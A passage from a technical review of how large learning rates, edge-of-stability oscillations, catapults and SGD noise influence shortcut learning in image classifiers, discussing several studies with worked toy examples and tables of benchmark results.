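To find out which training images cause the oscillations, Rosenfeld and Risteski trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent (*Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, 2023). At every step, they recorded the loss on each training image and picked out the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most. They then sorted these images by eye.

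The images came in pairs of groups that shared a conspicuous feature but had different labels. One pair was planes and other objects, both against a bright sky, and another was cars and trucks, both showing wheels and headlights. Strengthening the link from sky to "plane" lowers the loss on the planes and raises it by a similar amount on the other objects, so the two groups' gradients point in opposite directions. Rosenfeld and Risteski call these features opposing signals. They sorted the images by eye, which is subjective, but they also published the unsorted images for three architectures. The groups they examined had much larger gradients and curvature than random training images.

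Early in training, the network settles into a narrow valley where the gradients from two groups of images, planes with sky and other objects with sky, roughly cancel. As the valley sharpens, the network starts to oscillate across it. One step raises the probability of "plane" for every image with sky, which lowers the loss on the planes and raises it on the other objects. The next step does the reverse. Both groups are a small part of the data, so the overall loss barely changes at first, but the swings eventually grow large enough to cause a spike.

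The two-weight example reproduces this pattern. Suppose u is how strongly the network represents sky and v is how strongly its output layer uses sky as evidence for "plane". Half the sky images are planes, with a target of 1, and half are other objects, with a target of −1. With squared error, the average loss over the two groups is ½(uv)² + ½, so apart from the constant it is the loss in the table above, and the weights follow the same steps:

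| Step | Output uv | Loss on planes | Loss on other objects | Strength u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 1.60 |
| 1 | −0.94 | 1.87 | 0.002 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

The losses trade places, and by the second step the representation of sky has lost about 70% of its strength.

Rosenfeld and Risteski attribute the decline to the imbalance that each swing creates. With cross-entropy loss, if sky gives a plane a margin of 2 and a bird a margin of −2, the bird's gradient is about seven times as large as the plane's. The images that the cue harms therefore dominate the next step, which reduces the network's use of the cue. This imbalance alone explains only why the network returns to the point where the groups balance. In the example, the decline lasts because u shrinks, which also makes later swings smaller.

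To observe this in a real network, they passed a plain block of sky colour through the ResNet-18 at different points in training. The network quickly learned to link the block with "plane", and the feature norm (the size of the network's internal response) grew rapidly. The predicted probabilities then began to oscillate, and the feature norm slowly fell over the rest of training.

A second experiment trained a VGG-11 network at two learning rates, 0.1 and a much smaller one, which the paper gives as 0.0005 in some places and 0.005 in others. The test inputs included blocks of several colours and a picture of grass. The two runs were similar until the one with the larger rate reached the edge of stability. From then on, its feature norms slowly declined while oscillating, but at the small rate, the norms kept growing.

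This is the most direct evidence that large steps weaken a conspicuous cue, and it comes from training without minibatch noise. Rosenfeld and Risteski saw similar but less regular swings using SGD with batches of 128, because a batch may contain more of one group than of the other. But the feature norm is only an indirect measure of reliance on the cue, since a network can respond weakly to sky internally and still give that response a large weight in the output. Oscillation also isn't the only way to reduce the norms. Full-batch Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, reduced them quickly and soon stopped oscillating. Rosenfeld and Risteski also say that some methods that dampen oscillation improve generalisation.

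### Loss spikes and feature learning

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Catapults in SGD*, studied the loss spikes common in ordinary minibatch training. Each batch has its own curvature and so its own critical learning rate. In a demonstration with 100 artificial examples and a batch size of one, they doubled the size of one example and its label, which cut its critical rate to a quarter. They then set the learning rate between this value and the critical rate of the others, and the loss spiked only when SGD drew the enlarged example.

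On small subsets of CIFAR-10, between 94.7% and 97.3% of the steps that raised the training loss used a batch whose critical learning rate was below the actual learning rate. The loss spikes also lowered the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel (u² + v² in the two-weight example), as expected if they are catapults.

To connect loss spikes with features, Zhu and colleagues computed the average gradient outer product, a matrix that summarises how strongly a network's output responds to small changes in each input, averaged over the data. They then measured its alignment with the same matrix for the function that generated the labels. In one task there were 100 random inputs, and the label was the product of the first two plus a little noise. An alignment of 1 means the network responds to these two inputs in the right proportions and to nothing else. A network that responded equally to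 all 100 would score about 0.14.

| Batch size | 2,000 (full batch) | 50 | 10 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Test loss | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

All of these runs used half the critical learning rate for the full training set, and smaller batches produced more catapults. At a learning rate 20 times smaller, batch size made little difference. Zhu and colleagues also produced several catapults in full-batch descent by repeatedly raising the learning rate during training. Alignment and test performance improved as the catapults accumulated, so minibatches are a convenient way to produce catapults but not the only one. The benefit disappeared when the label depended equally on all the inputs, leaving no irrelevant ones to ignore.

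However, the 98 irrelevant inputs are not shortcuts. A shortcut gives the right answer for most of the training set, whereas these inputs have no relation to the label, even in training, and a network gains nothing lasting from using them. The experiments on photographs have a different problem. In a CelebA task of detecting glasses, the correct function was unknown, so Zhu and colleagues measured alignment with a stronger network that had 95.7% test accuracy. If that network used a shortcut, a network that learned the same shortcut would score higher on alignment.

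### Which training images benefit

A network at the edge of stability may also learn some images faster than others. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network with full-batch gradient descent to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-10. When it reached the edge of stability, they split the run into two copies with the same weights. One copy kept the learning rate of 0.01, and the other dropped to 0.005, which took it away from the edge for a while. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the learning rate after the split.

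They tracked four groups of 50 images: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, typical images with the wrong label, and images they had shifted away from the opposite class's average. With squared error, training at the edge of stability sped up learning on the shifted and mislabelled images and slowed it on the other two groups. When they shifted images by the same distance but in random directions, most of the advantage disappeared. Apparently, a group benefits only if its images push the weights in a common direction.

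It also has to keep producing large gradients. With cross-entropy loss, the gradients of the altered images shrank as the network learned them, and only the mislabelled images still benefited. Shortcut-conflicting images could plausibly meet both conditions. Waterbirds on land share a background associated with the wrong class, and their gradients stay large until the network classifies them correctly.

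But a faster fall in training loss doesn't show that the network has learned the core feature. In a two-dimensional demonstration by Kwag and colleagues, a network with 50 hidden units fitted a group of eight outliers using two units that hardly responded to the rest of the data. A network could similarly fit the 56 waterbirds on land and still fail on new ones. The effect also weakened with more classes. On five or ten classes of small ImageNet photographs, every group did better after the cut in learning rate. Their tests on shifted data used one run per setting, and the shift moved images further along the direction used in training without making any cue point to the wrong class.

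### From lower curvature to less use of a shortcut

In the two-weight example, a catapult does not reduce the network's reliance on the cue when the cue is a shortcut in the usual sense, one that predicts the label for most images but not all. Suppose 95% of the sky images are planes, the same proportion as in Waterbirds. The average loss is then ½(uv − 0.9)² plus a constant, so every minimum has uv = 0.9. At the flattest of these, u and v are both about 0.95 and the curvature is 1.8. A catapult can move the network from a sharp minimum to this one, but uv is still 0.9, so the output depends on sky exactly as much as before.

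Only a learning rate above 2/1.8, or about 1.1, makes all of these minima unstable. Even then, the network needs another feature that separates planes from the rest before it can stop relying on the sky. Rosenfeld and Risteski acknowledge a related gap in their formal analysis, which covers signals that oppose each other equally but not those that are partly useful. They suggest that instability may force a network to find an alternative to a spurious feature.

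None of the experiments on catapults and the edge of stability described here tests a network on data where a known shortcut has stopped working:

| Experiments | What they measure | Link to shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | curvature and ordinary test accuracy | none tested |
| Rosenfeld and Risteski | response to a visible cue, such as sky | inferred from feature norms and predictions |
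| Zhu and colleagues | sensitivity to relevant inputs | inferred from alignment |
| Kwag and colleagues | mainly training loss on groups of images | inferred from which groups benefit |
| Barsbey and colleagues | unbiased test accuracy at different learning rates | measured with known shortcuts |

Barsbey and colleagues measure the outcome directly, but they attribute it to confident mistakes that reweight the training data. Higher accuracy at large learning rates doesn't by itself show that catapults caused it. A more direct test would train networks with the full batch on a shortcut benchmark, at learning rates that do and do not reach the edge of stability, and compare their unbiased accuracy at the same training loss. Full-batch descent can produce every step of this mechanism, so the claim that it does not help against shortcuts would count against the mechanism, provided that the learning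 rates were large enough to cause oscillation.

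## Experiments on how many features a large learning rate keeps

Some experiments find that large learning rates make networks simpler, meaning that fewer units respond to a given image or that the network relies on fewer properties of the input. This seems to conflict with reports that large learning rates reduce reliance on shortcuts, because shortcut learning is usually explained by networks' existing preference for simple features. If large learning rates strengthened that preference, a bird classifier that used both the background and the bird might stop using the bird.

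### A training loss that stops falling

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) examines a common pattern in training with a large learning rate. The training loss soon levels off well above zero and stays there until the learning rate is lowered. Networks that spent longer on this plateau did better on test images. The test error of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 ranged from 12% to 35%, depending on the learning rate and its schedule.

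A model with one weight θ shows how training can neither converge nor diverge. For an input of 1, the output is θ², the correct output is 1, and the loss is ¼(1 − θ²)². Each step is

θ(new) = θ + ηθ(1 − θ²)

At the minimum, θ = 1, the curvature is 2, so the largest stable learning rate is 1. With η = 1.2, the weight ends up alternating between about 0.73 and 1.14, and the output between 0.53 and 1.30. The swings stay bounded because the loss flattens towards θ = 0. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that the weight also keeps jumping from one side of the minimum to the other when the inputs are random, if their range is narrow enough.

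### Noise that shrinks unneeded weights

The plateau matters because it keeps the noise in SGD from fading. A step of SGD is equivalent to a full-batch step on labels with random errors added. The variance of these errors is proportional to the training loss, so the noise would otherwise fade as the network fits its training data.

The effect of the noise also depends on the current weights. In a diagonal linear network, each input xᵢ is multiplied by two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, so the output is the sum of uᵢvᵢxᵢ over all inputs. An error in the label changes uᵢ in proportion to vᵢ, and vᵢ in proportion to uᵢ. The noise therefore causes large random changes in the weights of inputs whose weights are already large, and almost none where they are near zero.

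Noise that scales with a weight tends to shrink it. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average over many runs doesn't change, but a typical pair of steps includes one of each and leaves 75% of the weight. After 20 steps, a typical weight is down to about 6% of its original size. The gradient restores only the weights that the network needs to fit the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a theorem about a similar process, in which the unneeded weights decay exponentially to zero and the needed ones fluctuate around their correct values. Annealing then removes the fluctuations.

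One experiment trained a network on 80 examples with 200 random inputs each, only 20 of which affected the correct output. Because there were more inputs than examples, many different sets of weights fit the training data exactly. When SGD used large steps, the loss levelled off at about 0.03, and the network gradually stopped using the irrelevant inputs. The longer the plateau lasted, the lower the final test loss.

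Full-batch gradient descent with large steps also reached a plateau, but it produced much less sparsity and did not improve the test loss. Unlike catapults, this mechanism therefore generally needs minibatch noise, although there are exceptions, such as some problems where the inputs are not centred on zero.

### Active units in deep networks

The same effect is a conjecture for deep networks. To look for it, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the average share of units in a layer that were active for an image, counting units as one if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.95. They trained DenseNet-100, an image classifier with 100 layers, on CIFAR-10 and two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Near the output, typically 50% to 60% of the units were active after training with small learning rates, compared with 10% to 20% with larger ones. In the simplest CIFAR-100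 setting, the test error was 60% with small learning rates and 35% with large ones.

Fewer active units do not necessarily mean fewer learned features. In ResNet-18 networks trained with small steps, the filters in the early and middle layers stayed very close to their random starting values. Many active units in such a network may be responding to nearly random patterns, so the number of active units could fall even as the network learns more from the data.

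Large steps can also simplify a network too much. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units to fit a curve through 12 points. They raised the learning rate gradually during the first half of training, a procedure called warm-up, and then dropped it. When they increased the warm-up factor from 400 to 500, the network could no longer fit all the points. If the same thing happened on a shortcut benchmark, and the network failed to fit the images whose labels conflict with the shortcut, it would keep the shortcut.

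Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether sparser features cause the lower test error on natural images or merely accompany it.

### A narrow range of useful rates

Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, examined how large the initial learning rate should be. Most networks contain normalisation layers, which make the output insensitive to the overall size of many of the weights. As those weights grow, a step of a given length changes the network less, so the effect of a constant learning rate varies. Sadrtdinov and colleagues therefore held the size of the weights fixed.

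They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at a constant rate and then for another 200 at a small rate. Repeating this with many initial rates gave three main ranges, the second of which they split into 2A and 2B:

| Initial rate | During the first 200 epochs | After 200 epochs at a small rate |
|---|---|---|
| Range 1, low enough to converge | the network fits the training set | little or no improvement |
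| Range 2A, just above range 1 | the loss levels off above zero | the best accuracy, whatever the small rate |
| Range 2B, higher | the loss levels off at a higher value | lower accuracy, which depends on the small rate |
| Range 3, highest | accuracy stays at chance | sometimes better than using the small rate from the start |

Networks that started in range 2A ended up more accurate than any network trained at a constant rate in range 1. The boundary between these ranges depends partly on the length of training. When training could last up to 20,000 epochs instead of 200, some networks converged at constant rates just above the boundary and reached about the same accuracy as the annealed networks.

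In an earlier study by members of the same team, *Large Learning Rates Improve Generalization*, Lobacheva, Pockonechnyy and colleagues (2023) found that starting in range 2B and dropping straight to a small rate gave less accurate networks than using the small rate throughout. Sadrtdinov and colleagues recovered almost all of the lost accuracy by adding 200 epochs in range 2A before the final drop. An ordinary ResNet-18, trained with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, also did best when it started in range 2A, reaching about 95% accuracy.

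Lower curvature does not fully explain these differences. Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured sharpness by the average size of the minibatch gradients, which differed almost twofold between networks with similar test errors.

### Sixteen equally good features

To see which features the network keeps in each range, Sadrtdinov and colleagues built artificial data with 32 coordinates, grouped into 16 pairs. Each pair alone was enough to tell the two classes apart, and all the pairs had the same distribution, so none was simpler or more reliable than the others. They trained a small three-layer network on 512 examples, with 50 runs at each learning rate. They then tested it on one pair at a time, setting the other 15 to values on the boundary between the classes so that they gave no information.

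In range 1, the networks had similar accuracy on every pair but learned none of them reliably. Near the top of this range, they began to specialise, becoming much more accurate on one pair than on the rest. Specialisation peaked in range 2A and persisted after the learning rate dropped. In range 2B, accuracy fell on both single pairs and ordinary test examples because the networks were becoming unable to extract any useful pattern. These results differ from earlier reports that sparsity keeps increasing with the learning rate, although those reports mostly counted active units rather than input features.

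Specialisation helps against shortcuts only if the network specialises in the right feature. In this task, that feature could vary between runs with the random starting weights, and any feature was equally good. Even so, the best accuracy after starting in range 2A was only slightly higher than after starting in range 1.

Experiments on photographs give some evidence that the choice is not always random. Sadrtdinov and colleagues separated CIFAR-10 test images into four components: the constant background colour, coarse patterns, medium detail and fine detail. They tested the ResNet-18 on each component alone. In range 1, the network had similar accuracy on all four, slightly higher on background colour and coarse patterns. In range 2A, it did much better on medium detail than on the others, and in range 2B this advantage shrank.

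A blue sky would appear mainly in the background colour and coarse patterns, so we would expect this shift if moderately large rates reduced reliance on such backgrounds. But backgrounds can also contain plenty of medium detail, as a patch of bamboo does, so medium detail is not the same as the core feature. The result also varied with the architecture. A network with three convolutional layers did not clearly specialise, and a vision transformer relied more on coarse patterns unless the researchers extended the medium band to include some of them. Sadrtdinov and colleagues caution that the relationship may be more complex when some features are spurious.

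### A model in which large steps add a feature

In the model by Lu and colleagues, a network trained with small steps learns only the strong feature, which is comparable to a background, while one trained with large steps also learns the weak feature. Adding a second weight to the one-weight example above can show why. Here θ is the weight on the strong feature, φ is a much smaller weight on the weak feature, and the output is θ² + φ². Each step changes both weights in proportion to their current size and to the remaining error, 1 − θ² − φ². In Lu and colleagues' simulation, the strong feature was five times as long as the weak one, which makes the proportional change in θ 25 times that in φ.

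With small steps, the output rises smoothly to 1 and the error disappears. If θ grows tenfold on the way, φ grows by a factor of only 10^(1/25), or about 1.1.

With η = 1.2, the output alternates between 0.53 and 1.30, which are 0.47 below the target and 0.30 above it. This leaves a net upward push of 0.17 every two steps. The two changes to θ still cancel, because the overshoot occurs when θ is larger and so has a greater effect. But φ hardly changes from one step to the next, so the net push makes it grow by about 0.8% every two steps. At that rate, φ would grow more than fortyfold in 1,000 steps, and the weak feature could then contribute noticeably to the output.

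In the simulation, the network learned the weak feature at a learning rate of 1.2 but not at 0.1. The theorem assumes that the output keeps swinging by at least a fixed amount, so it does not cover training in which the swings die down.

Large steps therefore made the network learn an additional feature in this model, but concentrated it on fewer features in Sadrtdinov and colleagues' data. This may be because one feature dominates in this model, while all 16 features are equal in their data. In both cases, though, the network trained with small steps failed to learn a useful feature well.

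### When the sparsest solution uses the core feature

A preference for sparse solutions would favour the core feature under some conditions. Suppose one input to a diagonal linear network is a core feature that always predicts the class, and another is a shortcut that predicts it for 95% of the training examples. The sparsest exact solution uses the core feature alone, because a solution that relies on the shortcut also needs other inputs to correct the shortcut's mistakes.

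This argument fails if the training set has no conflicting images, as in the original version of MNIST-CIFAR.

It can also fail when the core feature takes many units to represent. If recognising birds takes 500 units, recognising the background takes 20, and memorising each of the roughly 240 conflicting images in Waterbirds takes one, then the shortcut solution needs about 260 units and is sparser than the solution that recognises birds. More data would eventually favour the core feature, as in Marty and colleagues' account of simplicity bias.

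Neither Andriushchenko and colleagues nor Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested their networks on data with a known shortcut, so their experiments don't show which of these cases is typical.

### Accuracy rises before activation sparsity

Barsbey and colleagues measured sparsity on shortcut benchmarks. As they increased the learning rate, unbiased accuracy and prunability began to rise at lower learning rates than activation sparsity did. Prunability is the proportion of a network's unbiased accuracy that remains after removing some of its units, combined over removals of 10% to 90%. They conclude that sparse activations are a downstream effect of large learning rates and not the cause of the better accuracy.

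Their figures for individual networks also suggest that activation sparsity predicts accuracy poorly. They measured sparsity by how well the largest 10% of the activations in the last hidden layer approximate the whole layer, so a higher score means that activity is concentrated in fewer units. On MNIST-CIFAR, a ResNet-18's scores varied only from 0.294 to 0.343 across learning rates, while its prunability varied from 0.311 to 0.737 and its unbiased accuracy varied by 21 points. A simpler convolutional network's scores varied much more, from 0.173 to 0.513, but its accuracy varied by only 17 points.

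Accuracy rose without sparse activations in this layer, which suggests that they are not necessary for the benefit. But the comparison is between learning rates, so it doesn't show which change came first within a training run. It also doesn't cover earlier layers, or measure how many input features a network relies on, as Sadrtdinov and colleagues did. A network that keeps its accuracy after losing many of its units is simple in another sense, so the result is stronger evidence against sparse activations as the cause than against simplicity in general.

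## A learning-rate sweep across shortcut benchmarks

Barsbey and colleagues measured how much a larger learning rate helps once a known shortcut stops working, a question the work on catapults and sparse features leaves open. They trained the same networks at a series of learning rates and tested them on data where the shortcut no longer predicted the class. Accuracy usually rose with the learning rate, but the gain ranged from 0.1 to more than 50 percentage points. On several benchmarks, smaller batches or a penalty on large weights worked about as well.

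### Datasets and training

Most of the results come from four image datasets: Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10, MNIST-CIFAR and Double MNIST. Barsbey and colleagues made the last of these by placing two digits side by side. The left digit determines the class, and the brighter right digit is the shortcut. The shortcut points to the wrong class in 2.5% of the training images in Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, and in 10% in the other two.

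They also used two artificial tasks with two classes each. In the parity task, the input contains two strings of zeros and ones, and the class depends on whether the longer string has an odd number of ones. The shortcut is whether the shorter string has an odd number of ones. The other task is to tell moons from stars, and the shortcut is the quadrant of the image that contains the shape. In both tasks, the shortcut is wrong for 10% of the training examples and 50% of the test examples, so a network that used only the shortcut would score 50% on the test set.

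The sweep used five main architectures. The simplest was a fully connected network with two hidden layers, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The others were a convolutional network similar to VGG-11 and three residual networks of increasing size: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-101-2.

In the standard set-up, Barsbey and colleagues used SGD with batches of 100 images, a constant learning rate and no penalty on the weights. They stopped training when the network classified every training image correctly, and averaged the results over at least three random seeds. They raised the learning rate until one of the runs diverged or lost more than 25% in test accuracy. The sweeps therefore leave out the rates at which training breaks down, which Sadrtdinov and colleagues included.

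Barsbey and colleagues tested whether networks trained with a small learning rate do worse only because training stops too early. They kept training ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST until its loss was below 0.00001. Its accuracy barely changed after it had fitted the training set, at either a small or a large learning rate.

### How much accuracy changed

The table gives the lowest and highest unbiased test accuracy in each sweep, in percent:

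| Dataset | Fully connected | Convolutional | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-101-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 72.7 to 76.1 | 88.2 to 91.5 | 68.3 to 91.5 | 55.7 to 86.4 | 61.6 to 85.3 |
| Double MNIST | 69.3 to 72.5 | 84.0 to 94.6 | 85.4 to 95.6 | 42.0 to 95.7 | 43.1 to 96.1 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 35.2 to 35.4 | 24.5 to 41.7 | 26.2 to 47.5 | 23.3 to 34.4 | 24.9 to 33.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 46.9 to 51.9 | 43.6 to 48.5 | 35.2 to 47.8 | 36.3 to 45.5 | 37.8 to 47.2 |

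On the artificial tasks, a fully connected network scored between 55.3% and 85.7% on parity and between 74.3% and 81.2% on moons and stars. The lowest parity score is close to the 50% that the shortcut alone would give.

These figures are the extremes of a sweep, so the lower one does not come from a tuned baseline. Tuning would probably rule out the smallest learning rates, and the gain over a tuned network would then be smaller than the one in the table.

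But ordinary tuning might also miss much of the benefit, because an ordinary validation set contains the same shortcut as the training set. If ResNet-18 classifies nearly all shortcut-aligned digits in Colored MNIST correctly at every learning rate, its 23-point gain on the unbiased test set comes from a gain of about 26 points on conflicting digits. Those digits make up 2.5% of an ordinary validation set, so the same improvement would raise accuracy there by about 0.6 points.

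The fully connected network gained the least. Its result on MNIST-CIFAR is hard to compare with the others, because Barsbey and colleagues gave it 25% conflicting images there and on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where it would otherwise have done badly. They also varied its learning rate on MNIST-CIFAR only between 0.001 and 0.01, while the range for ResNet-18 extended to 0.25. On Colored MNIST, the fully connected network had the same data as the others, but its accuracy changed by only 3.4 points across a 500-fold range of learning rates. These differences are hard to see in the paper's plots, which stretch each curve to fill its panel, so a rise of 0.1 points looks as steep as one of 21.

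Barsbey and colleagues conclude that the learning rate matters more in more expressive networks. This fits best on Double MNIST, where the two largest networks gained more than 50 points and the fully connected one gained about 3. On MNIST-CIFAR, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-101-2 gained only about half as much as ResNet-18, but their sweeps were also narrower, from 0.005 to 0.1. Where the larger networks gained more, it was mainly because they did so badly at their worst learning rate. Even at its best rate on Colored MNIST, ResNet-50 was about 5 points behind ResNet-18.

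Part of the gain on MNIST-CIFAR may be unrelated to the added digit. Barsbey and colleagues found that ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 also rose with the learning rate, from roughly 60% to 75%. If those accuracies come from the same learning rates as the 26.2% and 47.5% on MNIST-CIFAR, the digit lowered accuracy by about 34 points at the low rate and about 28 at the high rate. The improvement is larger in relative terms, since the network kept 44% of its ordinary accuracy at the low rate and 63% at the high rate, but by either measure most of the loss remained even at the best learning rate.

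Double MNIST gives cleaner evidence because plain digits are easy to classify. The network that Nam and colleagues trained on digits without a colour shortcut reached 96.4% accuracy. General digit recognition therefore had little room to improve, and most of ResNet-50's gain from 42.0% to 95.7% probably comes from relying less on the brighter digit.

### Faces and hair colour

The gain was smaller on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. Barsbey and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer, a network that compares patches of an image with one another, using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. At learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.0001, worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

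The paper's description reverses the usual roles of gender and hair colour, so it is not entirely clear what the network was predicting. The accuracy figures fit the usual version, in which hair colour is the label. In that version, Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1% on the worst group with standard training, and *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports 45% on blond men. This makes a mistake in the description more likely but doesn't prove it, since a network that predicts gender might also do badly on blond men.

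If the label was hair colour, a gain of 7 points is modest. Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.3% on the worst group by minimising the loss of whichever group was doing worst and stopping training early. But their method needs gender and hair colour labels for every training photograph, while changing the learning rate needs no extra labels. Barsbey and colleagues report a similar pattern on Waterbirds but give no accuracy figures for it.

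### Other settings that help

If a large learning rate had a unique effect on shortcuts, other changes to training shouldn't match it. Barsbey and colleagues tried six alternatives with ResNet-18:

- Smaller batches, apparently from 100 images down to 3.
- More momentum.
- An L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the loss.
- An L2 penalty, which adds their squares.
- Focal loss, which multiplies each example's cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the right class. With γ = 2, the loss of an example at p = 0.9 shrinks to a hundredth, so training concentrates on the examples that the network gets wrong.
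- Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation, or ASAM, which looks for nearby weights where the loss is higher and follows the gradient from there. This steers the network towards flatter minima.

The best unbiased accuracy for each was:

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 46.4% | 95.7% |
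| L1 penalty | 90.3% | 46.1% | 95.9% |
| L2 penalty | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 40.4% | 95.9% |
| ASAM | 91.0% | 34.1% | 95.8% |
| Large learning rate with L2 penalty | 94.3% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

On Colored MNIST, every alternative came within about 2.5 points of tuning the learning rate. On Double MNIST, the L2 penalty and smaller batches did slightly better than tuning the learning rate. Only focal loss and ASAM fell well short, and only on MNIST-CIFAR.

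Differences of one or two percentage points mean little here. On Colored MNIST, the lowest accuracy in the learning-rate sweep was 72.3% in this set of experiments but 68.3% in the main set, although both sweeps used ResNet-18 and started at a learning rate of 0.001. The highest accuracies were closer, at 92.2% and 91.5%.

Momentum is hardly an alternative to a large learning rate. When the gradient keeps pointing the same way, momentum m makes the steps grow until they are 1/(1 − m) times as long. The alternatives' lowest scores were mostly close to those of plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, so Barsbey and colleagues probably varied the alternatives at that rate. Their highest momentum, 0.99, would then eventually make the steps 100 times as long, as if the rate were 0.1, so it is unsurprising that it worked nearly as well as a large learning rate.

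Smaller batches, like larger learning rates, increase the noise in SGD. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* identifies batch size as a second critical factor, and *The Silent Helper* likewise links stronger implicit regularisation to higher worst-group accuracy.

Weight penalties are a more independent comparison, and they don't always help. When Sagawa and colleagues used a very strong L2 penalty in standard training, worst-group test accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3% on Waterbirds and from 41.1% to 37.8% on CelebA. Their networks could no longer fit the training set and fit the rarest group worst, with a training accuracy of only 35.7% for that group on Waterbirds. A milder penalty that still lets the network fit the conflicting images may instead raise worst-group accuracy. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work as Intended?* also warns that regularisation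 can suppress both the shortcuts and the features that cause the label.

On MNIST-CIFAR, ASAM raised accuracy only from 26.3% to 34.1%, about a third of the gain from raising the learning rate. ASAM seeks flat minima directly, so it should have done better if large learning rates worked only by finding flatter minima. However, the published figures don't include the sharpness of these networks, so ASAM may have failed to make them flat enough. It also did well on the two digit datasets.

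Barsbey and colleagues argue that the learning rate is unusual in consistently combining accuracy with prunability and use of core features. The highest values of each measure aren't enough to test this claim, because they may come from different settings. On MNIST-CIFAR, for instance, the L1 penalty reached a prunability of 0.845, compared with 0.690 for the learning rate, but possibly at a strength that reduced accuracy.

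The results of ordinary SGD can differ by more than 50 points depending on the learning rate, so a new remedy for shortcuts should have to beat ordinary SGD at a large learning rate.

### Measuring which features a network uses

Unbiased accuracy shows that a network does better without the shortcut, but not how. For that, Barsbey and colleagues used a class-selectivity index, which measures how strongly a unit in the last hidden layer responds to one class:

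selectivity = ρ × (a − b)/(a + b)

Here a is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, b is its average for the other classes, and ρ is the share of images in the preferred class that activate it. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If a unit averages 4 for frogs and 1 for the other classes, and 90% of frogs activate it, its selectivity is 0.9 × 3/5 = 0.54. If only 10% of frogs activate it, its selectivity is 0.06.

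They computed the index on the unbiased test set, where a unit that responds only to colour doesn't favour any digit. They then averaged it over units to score the network's use of core features. Across learning rates, ResNet-18's score ranged from 0.380 to 0.630 on Colored MNIST and from 0.225 to 0.371 on MNIST-CIFAR.

Replacing the class with the shortcut in the class-selectivity index gives a bias-selectivity index, and comparing the two indices shows whether a unit responds more to the digit or to its colour. By the end of training on Colored MNIST, 55.4% of units in one ResNet-18 and 85.9% in another responded more to the digit, presumably at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.1 respectively. At the larger rate, nearly all the units that favoured the digit after about ten steps still did at the end of training, while units that favoured colour were much less stable.

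Selectivity can change a lot with little change in accuracy. On Double MNIST, the fully connected network's selectivity score ranged from 0.220 to 0.485, while its accuracy varied by only 3 points. This may be partly because the index doesn't account for the output layer, which can give a selective unit very little weight. A network can also represent a class through a combination of units that aren't individually selective.

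The features a network represents can therefore differ from those it uses. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* examines the represented features by retraining only the last layer on data where the shortcut no longer matches the class. If accuracy then improves, the earlier layers already contained useful information about the core feature, and the original output layer was using it poorly.

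The second main measure, integrated gradients, is a way of dividing a network's output among the pixels of an image. It starts from a baseline image x′ and changes it gradually into the real image x. The attribution to pixel i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the way

where f is the network's output. Suppose the output is the product of two pixels, and they change from 0 and 0 to 2 and 3. The gradient for the first pixel averages 1.5 on the way, so its attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The second gets 3 × 1 = 3, and together they account for the final output of 6.

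Attribution works well on Double MNIST, where the two digits occupy different pixels. At large learning rates, a greater share of the attribution fell on the dimmer left digit, and the class-selectivity index showed the same pattern across all five architectures. On Colored MNIST, attribution can't separate the digit from its colour because they occupy the same pixels.

Integrated gradients also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel in the real image gets an attribution of zero, even though the black gap inside the digit 0 is part of its shape. The images between the baseline and the real image are partly faded and unlike those in the training set, so the network may respond to them oddly. Barsbey and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 results with those from DeepLIFT, another attribution method, and found no important difference. The results are therefore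 less likely to be an artefact of one method, but both methods could share a weakness.

For natural photographs, they added two measures of where the attribution falls. One is the share of attribution that falls on the background, which is located with a segmentation network, DeepLabV3. The other is the entropy of the attribution map, which is higher when attribution is spread over more of the image. For example, the entropy is 1.39 if four regions get 25% each, and 0.59 if one gets 85% and the others get 5% each.

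Both are imperfect measures of shortcut use. The first depends on finding an object's edge correctly in a 32 × 32 pixel image, and it counts a misleading colour or texture on the object as part of the object. The second would be low for a network that relied only on one small patch of sky.

### Do ordinary datasets contain hidden shortcuts?

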